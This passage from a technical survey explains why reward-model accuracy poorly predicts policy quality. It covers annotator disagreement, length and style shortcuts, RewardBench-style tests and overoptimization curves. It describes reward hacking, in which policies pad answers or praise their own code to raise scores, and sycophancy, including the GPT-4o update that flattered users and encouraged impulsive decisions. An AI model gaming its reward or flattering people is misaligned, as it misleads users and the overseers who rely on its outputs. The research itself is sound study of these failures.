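Developers often replace the individual labels with a majority vote. With a large panel, the reward model in the example would score 100%, and the test labels would no longer reflect the minority view. With three randomly chosen annotators per pair, the minority view wins the vote 22% of the time, so the score would be 78%. The score changes with the way labels are combined, even though the reward model and the population stay the same.

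Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that such disputes are common. They obtained the individual annotations for two datasets: MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

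They then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes, and pairs often had more than one. Length or level of detail played a part in 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Ambiguous prompts contributed to about a fifth in each. For example, one prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's qualities, and the other played along with a command prompt. Factual errors and broken outputs, which might give annotators a clear reason to prefer one response, contributed to only 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

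Standard reward models didn't recognize these disputes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two scores signals that people disagree, using AUC, for which 0.5 is guessing. They also trained a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for each response, so that it can represent a split in opinion:

| Reward model, tested on MultiPref | Accuracy (%) | AUC for finding disputed pairs |
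|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 65.1 | 0.49 |
| Nemotron 70B | 63.8 | 0.40 |
| Bradley–Terry 8B, majority labels | 66.3 | 0.46 |
| Mean and variance 8B | 66.4 | 0.62 |

The last two models have practically the same accuracy, but only one of them can identify, even partly, which pairs people disagree about. The other models were no better than guessing at this, and often worse. Training a policy with one of those models pushes it about as strongly toward one side of a dispute as toward an answer everyone prefers.

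In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze such cases as hidden context, meaning anything that influences the annotator's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, what instructions they followed, or their mood that day. In their example, users of a college admissions chatbot choose whether to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content.

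Suppose that 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot omits the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 units if it mentions the grant. On average, mentioning it is worth 4 units and omitting it is worth 0.8. But omitting it wins 80% of the comparisons. A reward model that favors omission is therefore 80% accurate, the highest possible, while one that ranks the answers by average benefit is only 20% accurate.

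Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what Bradley–Terry training does in this situation. With unlimited data and every pair of responses compared equally often, it ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the alternatives:

$$\text{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

for $K$ possible responses. This can differ from both average benefit and majority preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

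| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The trained reward model ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. Its accuracy over the three pairs is 67%, while the ranking A, B, C would get 73%. So even with unlimited data, the standard loss doesn't always produce the most accurate ranking. Removing C from the comparisons would also reverse the order of A and B, so the scores depend on which other responses the developer collected.

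Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training does recover the order of average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response. But no method can always recover that order from comparisons alone, because the comparisons show which response each person prefers but not how strongly. More held-out comparisons of the same kind can't reveal a wrong order either.

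They tested a practical case with HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on all of it doesn't know whether the annotator of a given pair was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They measured accuracy on helpfulness pairs, and also how often each model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

| Training data and scoring | Helpfulness accuracy (%) | Harmful response preferred (%) |
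|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness pairs | 72.6 | 52.4 |
| Harmlessness pairs | 49.5 | 3.7 |
| Both | 68.2 | 25.1 |
| Both, distribution of scores, average | 66.2 | 32.1 |
| Both, distribution of scores, pessimistic | 66.2 | 13.4 |

The last two rows use the same trained model, which predicts a range of possible scores for each response. Ranking by the average of the range gives the usual reward. Ranking by a value near the bottom penalizes responses that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. Ranking near the bottom favored harmful responses less than half as often as ranking by the average, with no change in helpfulness accuracy.

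Newer work has looked at whether developers can separate disagreement from carelessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how consistently people rated similar cases in a dataset about harmful content. Consistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate group of bad annotators for a developer to remove. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, points out that with three annotators per item, a two-to-one split could mean a real difference in standards or that one person misread the post.

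How well a reward model appears to handle disputed responses can depend on how disagreement is measured. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared reward model scores with average human ratings and found a Spearman correlation of 0.33 over all responses. Among the most disputed responses, the correlation fell to about zero when disagreement was measured by the share of annotator pairs who gave different ratings, but stayed between 0.32 and 0.38 when it was measured by the share of annotators outside the majority. A developer who reports accuracy on "disputed" pairs could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on how they define a dispute.

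## Length, style and flattery as shortcuts to high accuracy

A reward model can match annotators' choices without measuring the qualities that led to them. If annotators often pick the longer answer because it contains more information, a reward model that mostly measures length will agree with them more often than chance. Held-out pairs from the same annotators won't reveal this, because the annotators tend to prefer longer answers in those pairs too.

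### How a shortcut passes the test

A harmless correlation in the data can turn into a bad policy in four steps:

1. Some surface feature, such as length, appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones.
2. The reward model learns to score the feature, because length or formatting is usually easier to detect than a factual error.
3. The developer tests the reward model on a random part of the same data. The feature predicts the label there as well, so relying on it raises accuracy.
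4. Optimization raises the reward in whatever way is easiest. Adding words or bullet points is easier than being right more often, so the policy's responses gain the feature without the quality that used to come with it.

Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the held-out pairs. Reward model E ignores length, while F leans toward long responses:

| Reward model | Longer response won | Shorter response won | Pooled accuracy |
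|---|---|---|---|
| E | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| F | 80% | 45% | 66% |

F looks slightly better, but it picks correctly less than half the time when the shorter response is better. On a test where length and quality were unrelated, F would score 62.5% and E would still score 65%.

More generally, let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the feature points to the right answer. If relying on the feature gains $g$ points of accuracy on those pairs and loses $l$ points on the others, pooled accuracy changes by

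$$p\,g - (1-p)\,l$$

Favoring longer responses raises pooled accuracy as long as $l/g$ is less than $p/(1-p)$, where $l$ is the accuracy lost on pairs that the shorter response won, $g$ is the accuracy gained on the remaining pairs, and $p$ is the share of all pairs in that remaining group. If $p$ is 60%, pooled accuracy rises as long as the reward model loses less than 1.5 points on the pairs that the shorter response won for each point it gains on the rest.

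### How much of the reward is length

Singhal and his coauthors measured each step for length in 2023, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote a good and a bad response on instruction. These are the main results of Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*:

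| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the trained reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average response length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average response length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
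| Wins against the starting policy, PPO with learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting policy, PPO with length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, longer responses won only 55.7% of comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model had amplified a slight preference for longer responses in the data.

To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, researchers sorted responses into 20-token length groups and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, PPO raised the average reward by 0.82, but only by 0.02 among responses of similar length. On Stack, a much larger share of the gain remained among responses of similar length, probably because the starting policy's answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

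They also replaced the learned reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$r(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. This reward contains no information about quality, but the resulting policies beat the starting policy about as often as those trained with the learned reward.

Language models simulating human annotators judged these comparisons, and they may favor long answers. But that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while responses from the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevents the policy from simply repeating itself, so it writes longer answers by being more descriptive.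 If so, PPO on the formula improved the answers somewhat, and the learned reward model added little beyond that.

One remedy is to balance the training pairs so that longer and shorter responses win equally often. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 61.9%. A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have rejected the balanced reward model, even though the policy trained with it won 57% of comparisons against the policy trained with the original and gave shorter answers, averaging 148 tokens instead of 257.

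Balancing didn't work everywhere. On WebGPT it left the reward model's accuracy barely above chance, at 52.6%, perhaps partly because balancing discards data. On RLCD the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the new policy won just 44% of comparisons against the old one.

The training process may help explain why the length bias persists. Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each training pair. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. When the model was confidently wrong, the shorter response was usually the preferred one. They suspect that a small number of easy pairs, in which length gives the right answer, has a disproportionate effect on training.

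### A scorer that only counts length

Frick and colleagues included a scorer in their benchmark that prefers the longer response. It agreed with 59.8% of the human votes, slightly more than NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 reward model did. On the questions with checkable answers, its accuracy was only 46%, the lowest of any model tested. Its accuracy was within two points of 50% in four of the five subjects, but a poor result on short programming problems pulled the average down.

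The length shortcut doesn't always favor the longer response. Kim and colleagues found that the correct solutions in the original RewardBench's math pairs were usually shorter.

The votes that went to the shorter response show how much each reward model depends on length:

| Reward model | Accuracy on all votes (%) | Accuracy when the shorter response won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6 | 55.8 |
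| Starling 34B | 62.9 | 39.2 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1 | 45.8 |
| Eurus 7B | 62.0 | 39.8 |
| Length only | 59.8 | 6.1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 59.3 | 62.7 |

Starling's accuracy is 3.6 points higher than Nemotron's overall but more than 23 points lower on pairs where the shorter response won. If the longer response won about 60% of the votes, as the length-only result suggests, then on the pairs where it won, Starling was right roughly 79% of the time and Nemotron roughly 57%.

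A reward model that doesn't favor longer responses won't necessarily produce a more popular policy. Nemotron was the most accurate when people had voted for the shorter response, but people liked the policy trained with it least. Across the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues used for training, accuracy on these votes correlated at −0.36 with the popularity of the resulting policies. Nine models are too few to show that resisting length makes a policy less popular. A simple explanation may be that the people voting on the policies also liked longer answers.

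Style affected the human votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the policies' scores for style, reward models' accuracy on those votes predicted the scores slightly less well, while their accuracy on checkable answers predicted the scores as well as before.

### Style that favors the wrong answer

Votes don't show whether people chose a response for its style or its content. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by presenting the same content in several styles. It includes a correct and an incorrect response to each of 1,327 prompts. GPT-4o wrote nearly all of the responses, so a reward model couldn't pick the correct one by recognizing which one came from a stronger language model. The exceptions were harmful responses, which came from a model without safety training.

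They then made three versions of every response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. For chat prompts, the concise versions averaged 40 tokens and the formatted ones more than 400. Comparing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt. The two responses have the same style in three pairs, the correct response is more detailed or formatted in another three, and the incorrect response is more detailed or formatted in the remaining three.

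| Reward model | Style favors correct response (%) | Same style (%) | Style favors incorrect response (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the highest average among nearly 40 reward models, but its accuracy fell below chance when style favored the incorrect response. In those cases, it scored 28.4% on math and 30.7% on code.

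BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average accuracy but opposite biases. BTRM strongly favors long, formatted responses, while SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO, does better when the correct response is the plainer one. Training against BTRM would probably make a policy wordier, and training against SOLAR might make it terser.

For example, an 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Ending the wrong sentence with a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the score to 4.66.

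Liu and colleagues also looked for these biases in policies that other researchers had trained with PPO against four reward models. Reward models that did better on chat pairs with misleading style tended to produce policies whose benchmark scores depended less on style. Across math, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench results correlated at 0.55 with policy performance, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With only four reward models, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

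Newer reward models that reason before giving a verdict do much better. The best model that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) averages 87.1% on RM-Bench, 17 points higher than the leading model of 2024. Most of the improvement is in math and code, and the model's accuracy on chat is still only 74.9%.

### Rewriting the test pairs

Another way to expose a shortcut is to change a feature that shouldn't matter and see whether accuracy falls. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to pairs from the original RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models. Three of them, with accuracy before and after some of the changes:

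| Change | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and responses | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Answer formats of math solutions swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
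| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The math result is the clearest case of a shortcut. In RewardBench, every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one has it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. Skywork's accuracy fell by about 22 points, so many of its original successes had depended on the format. InternLM2 had almost the same original accuracy but was unaffected by the swap.

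The code comments are deliberately misleading, but they don't affect what the programs do. A policy would rarely write comments like these by accident, but it could still learn to praise its own work if the praise raised the reward model's score.

A reward model's accuracy can drop for reasons other than reliance on a shortcut. Replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets lowered accuracy to between 53% and 59% for the three models in the table, but the unfamiliar characters may have made the text unreadable to them. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning slightly, since a language model wrote them and Wu and colleagues checked only a few.

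The changes also altered the ranking of the reward models. Of the seven that output only a score, the one most accurate on the original pairs no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes.

They then trained a sturdier reward model by penalizing it for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. For a response $y$ with human rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

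where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, the first term fits the ratings directly. The table compares the sturdier model with one trained without the penalty:

| Category | Original pairs, standard → sturdier | Changed pairs, standard → sturdier |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
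| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

The more robust model is less accurate in all four categories of the original benchmark, but using it led to better responses. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses, and then fine-tuned a policy on the selected responses. A Llama 3 70B judge preferred the more robust model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

Longer answers don't seem to explain the advantage. When the two responses were within three tokens of each other in length, the sturdier model won 58% and 57% of the best-of-64 comparisons on two sets of prompts. With the fine-tuned policy it won 52%, which is too close to 50% to mean much with at most 250 comparisons. No people judged the results, so the automated judge may share some other bias with the sturdier model.

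### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Generative reward models write out their reasons, so researchers can check whether a correct verdict rests on a shortcut. Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared models' reasons with those of human experts. They took response pairs from HelpSteer3, in which annotators explain their choices, and used GPT-5 to split each explanation into separate points. Each model tested gave a verdict and its five most important reasons, and another language model matched those reasons to the annotators' points.

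Their score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the model found:

$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{matched points in example } k}{\text{human points in example } k}$$

Each reason can match only one human point, so a single vague complaint can't count several times. Partial matches earn partial credit.

OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency, or agreement with a human expert's reasons, was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted ads of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. Both models correctly chose response B. The expert had noted that response A exceeded 100 characters and never named the game, and o3 found both problems. The o3-mini model matched none of the expert's four points. It instead praised B for its emoji and for a heading that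 labeled the ads as under 100 characters, so it would presumably have favored B even if B's ads had been too long.

Wang and colleagues found that rewarding a Qwen model only for correct verdicts made its reasons worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they also rewarded the model for correct reasons, its consistency rose to 37%. The reward for correct verdicts rose about equally in both training runs.

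The better reasons also helped in reinforcement learning. A policy trained with the improved reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, while one trained with the verdict-only model scored 62.0%. On hard prompts the scores were closer, at 21.2% and 19.1%, and their margins of error overlapped. This agrees with *R-Align*, where a score that also checked the rationale predicted policy quality much better than accuracy did.

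The paper calls this problem "deceptive alignment", but that term usually means that a model behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal, and these experiments show no evidence of one. A low consistency score also doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut. The verdict may rest on good reasons that the annotator didn't mention, and the model's written reasons may not be what produced it. The check can't be run on reward models that output only a score.

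### Flattery and the GPT-4o rollback

Flattery and agreement with the user, which researchers call sycophancy, are harder to deal with than length because people often like them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed about 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, using a language model to label the responses for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of which response people chose, with the other features held constant.

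"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also reports how the reward model used to train Claude 2 judged responses to common misconceptions. The reward model preferred a well-written response that agreed with the user's mistake to a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a fuller correction that explained the mistake, but for the most difficult misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time.

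The best-known failure of this kind in a released product began on April 25, 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It described the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update had been generally positive, and users in a limited trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, a decision it later called wrong. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations specifically measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk.

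OpenAI's explanation resembles the mechanism for length. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first post, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and let behavior problems block a launch even when other results look good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early testing phase and to give more weight to hands-on checks.

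The case is only an analogy for reward model accuracy, because the checks that looked good were evaluations of the finished chatbot and a trial with users. Neither post gives the held-out accuracy of any reward model. As with pooled accuracy, the overall results were favorable, but no one separately measured the behavior that failed. The case also shows that testing the policy directly can miss the same kind of problem, even though it is more informative than testing the reward model.

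### When people really do prefer the feature

Length, lists and a friendly tone sometimes make an answer better. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a longer answer may be more informative. In those cases, a reward model that ignored such features would mispredict what people want. A correlation in ordinary preference data can't show whether people prefer an answer because of one of these features, since many features vary at once.

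Counterfactual pairs can help detect shortcuts. Each pair consists of two versions of the same response that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. A reward model should prefer the version with more of the feature if people do, but if only the reward model prefers it, the feature is probably a shortcut.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model first rewrote a response to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites because, without the second one, a reward model might react to traces of the rewriting instead of the feature.

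Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues then computed skew and miscalibration. Skew is how often the model prefers the version with the stronger feature, which should be close to how often people do. Miscalibration is how often the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

Four reward models trained on Skywork's preference data strongly favored lists, but so did people, and the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. The models' preference for lists mostly reflected a real human preference, but a measure of only how strongly the models favored each feature would have made it look like one of their worst biases.

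Sycophancy shows why both the overall rate and the disagreement on individual pairs are necessary. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, so their overall rate looked fine. Yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50%. Language models used as judges had a more obvious problem, choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

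The training data explains part of the reward models' preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response used jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used lists, 65.5% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and the preferred response was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model on the counterfactual pairs. As with length on WebGPT, training can turn a small imbalance into a much stronger preference.

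These comparisons have limits. Rewriting a response rarely changes just one feature; a longer version, for example, may contain more facts. The questions were single English prompts, and those used to test vagueness were about research, where a vague answer is clearly worse. With three annotators per pair, some of the measured disagreement is noise in the human labels. The method only covers features that somebody thought to test, although newer automated audits also search for unexpected ones. And a reward model can match people's preference for flattery even when the flattery isn't good for them.

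Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained reward models on counterfactual pairs. They added a bias such as jargon to rejected responses and trained the models to keep ranking these below the chosen ones. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the training discouraged these features even where people wanted them. The average RewardBench score hardly changed, so it didn't reflect the improvements or the overcorrections.

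## How optimization moves responses away from the test set

Long answers, lists and flattery are common enough in ordinary responses that a developer can collect pairs to test for them. Other failures rarely appear in a held-out set and become common only after optimization.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses is bad, but the reward model scores it above everything else. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response. If the reward model gets all of those pairs wrong and 75% of the others right, its accuracy is 74.85% instead of 75%. On a test of 2,000 pairs, the flaw reduces the number of correct pairs by about three, while chance alone changes it by about 20.

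Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the sample contains one. The probability is

$$1 - 0.999^{\,n}$$

which is 1.6% for n = 16, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. Best-of-n moves the output distribution away from the starting policy by a KL divergence of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats. At that distance, a flaw that cost 0.15 points of accuracy spoils most of the answers.

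Reinforcement learning can go further. A policy that writes only the bad responses has a KL divergence of just log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting policy. If the bad responses were one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats. PPO runs often move much further than that, so rarity gives little protection. One summarization policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained reached a KL divergence of about 250. Much of the movement in a real run is unrelated to any particular flaw, and PPO has to sample a bad response before it can reinforce it. But a run that samples 50,000 responses would produce about 50 bad ones even if the policy didn't change.

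### The rise and fall of the gold reward

In the same study that compared validation losses, Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes as this distance grows. They optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO without a KL penalty. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6 billion. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

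They describe the curves with two formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and let $R$ be the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the optimization method:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward $R$ | $d(a - b\,d)$ | $d(a - b\log d)$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
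| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

The last three rows follow from the first by setting the slope, or the reward itself, to zero. A best-of-n curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$ peaks at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain disappears at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. If the law holds, a developer using best-of-n is therefore unlikely to lose the whole gain, but PPO has no comparable barrier to reaching that point.

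The evidence for the best-of-n formula is good. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the result of an experiment with n up to 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula is more of a useful approximation. It can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at zero, but it extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried.

Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was nearly the same for every size, so the benefit of a larger reward model came from a weaker decline. More training data also helped. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

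One prompt in their experiments is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado highest. That sentence's proxy score was almost four times as high as the sponge answer's, but its gold score was −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, and at n = 30,000 the highest-scored response was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

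Two of their other results are less intuitive. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so the penalty only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

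KL divergence is also a poor way to compare PPO with best-of-n. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence to reach the same gold reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, and PPO's gold reward peaked somewhat higher.

All of these curves use a reward model in place of human judges, but Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same shape with people. They trained several policies against an early reward model, varying the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

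They also measured how agreement with people changes when the responses come from a better policy. ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs written by a policy trained only to imitate human summaries. Although ROUGE itself was unchanged, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on pairs from a policy trained with human feedback. The learned reward models still agreed with labelers on 62% of those pairs.

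### What accuracy would predict if errors were random

Some loss is unavoidable with any imperfect reward model, because selecting for high scores also selects for positive errors. The formula given earlier, which assumes that the errors are independent noise, has a short derivation.

As before, the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. For two random responses, the gold difference has variance $2\sigma_r^2$ and the proxy difference has variance $2\sigma_r^2 + 2\sigma^2$. The correlation between the two differences is

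$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign. To find how often that happens, plot the gold difference and the noise difference as a point in the plane, each divided by its standard deviation. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. One line through the origin separates positive from negative gold differences, and another does the same for the proxy. The lines meet at an angle $\theta$ with $\cos\theta = \rho$. The signs disagree in the two wedges between the lines, which cover a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of all directions, so

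$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

Among responses with a given proxy score, the average gold reward is $\rho^2$ times that score, with both measured from their means. The share of the proxy gain that is real is therefore

$$s = \rho^2 = \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

A related quantity is the gain in gold reward compared with what a perfect reward model would achieve using the same number of samples. Under these assumptions, that is $\rho$ instead of $\rho^2$:

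| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real | Best-of-n gain compared with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 65% | 21% | 45% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

A reward model with 75% accuracy would thus achieve 71% of the possible improvement, but only half of the gain in its scores would be real.

The departures from this curve that Wen and colleagues measured point to errors other than independent noise. The derivation shows why accuracy can't detect such errors. It assumes the noise is the same for every response, including the extremely high-scoring ones that optimization selects.

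Accuracy on random pairs depends mostly on ordinary responses because extreme ones are rare. Two reward models that are equally noisy on ordinary responses can therefore have similar accuracy but behave very differently at the top of the range.

To see how large the effect can be, take a reward model with 75% accuracy and independent noise, and give it the one-in-1,000 flaw. Let the gold reward have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over ordinary responses, and let the bad responses have a gold reward of −3. These are the expected results of best-of-n:

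| n | KL divergence (nats) | Bad response selected | Gold reward without the flaw | Gold reward with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 2.29 | −1.05 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.9% | 2.72 | −3.00 |

Up to n = 10, the two reward models give almost the same results. At n = 1,000, one produces excellent answers and the other answers worse than the starting policy's, even though their accuracies are 75% and 74.85%.

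A win rate computed with the same reward model would not reveal the problem either. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that, according to the reward model that did the selecting, best-of-n beats a random response from the starting policy with probability $n/(n+1)$. This holds whatever the reward model's quality, because best-of-n picks the response that the model scores highest. At n = 1,000, the win rate is 99.9% in both of the last two columns. The regret measured by the true reward can still grow with both n and the reward model's error.

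If distance from the starting policy makes accuracy unreliable, limiting that distance should make accuracy more reliable. Wen and colleagues found some evidence for this in a separate set of PPO runs. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the policy's share of the possible gain was 0.48 without a KL penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, and 0.63 with a penalty of 0.10. However, the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy as the penalty increased, perhaps because the penalty limited how much the policies could differ.

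### When a low test error is enough

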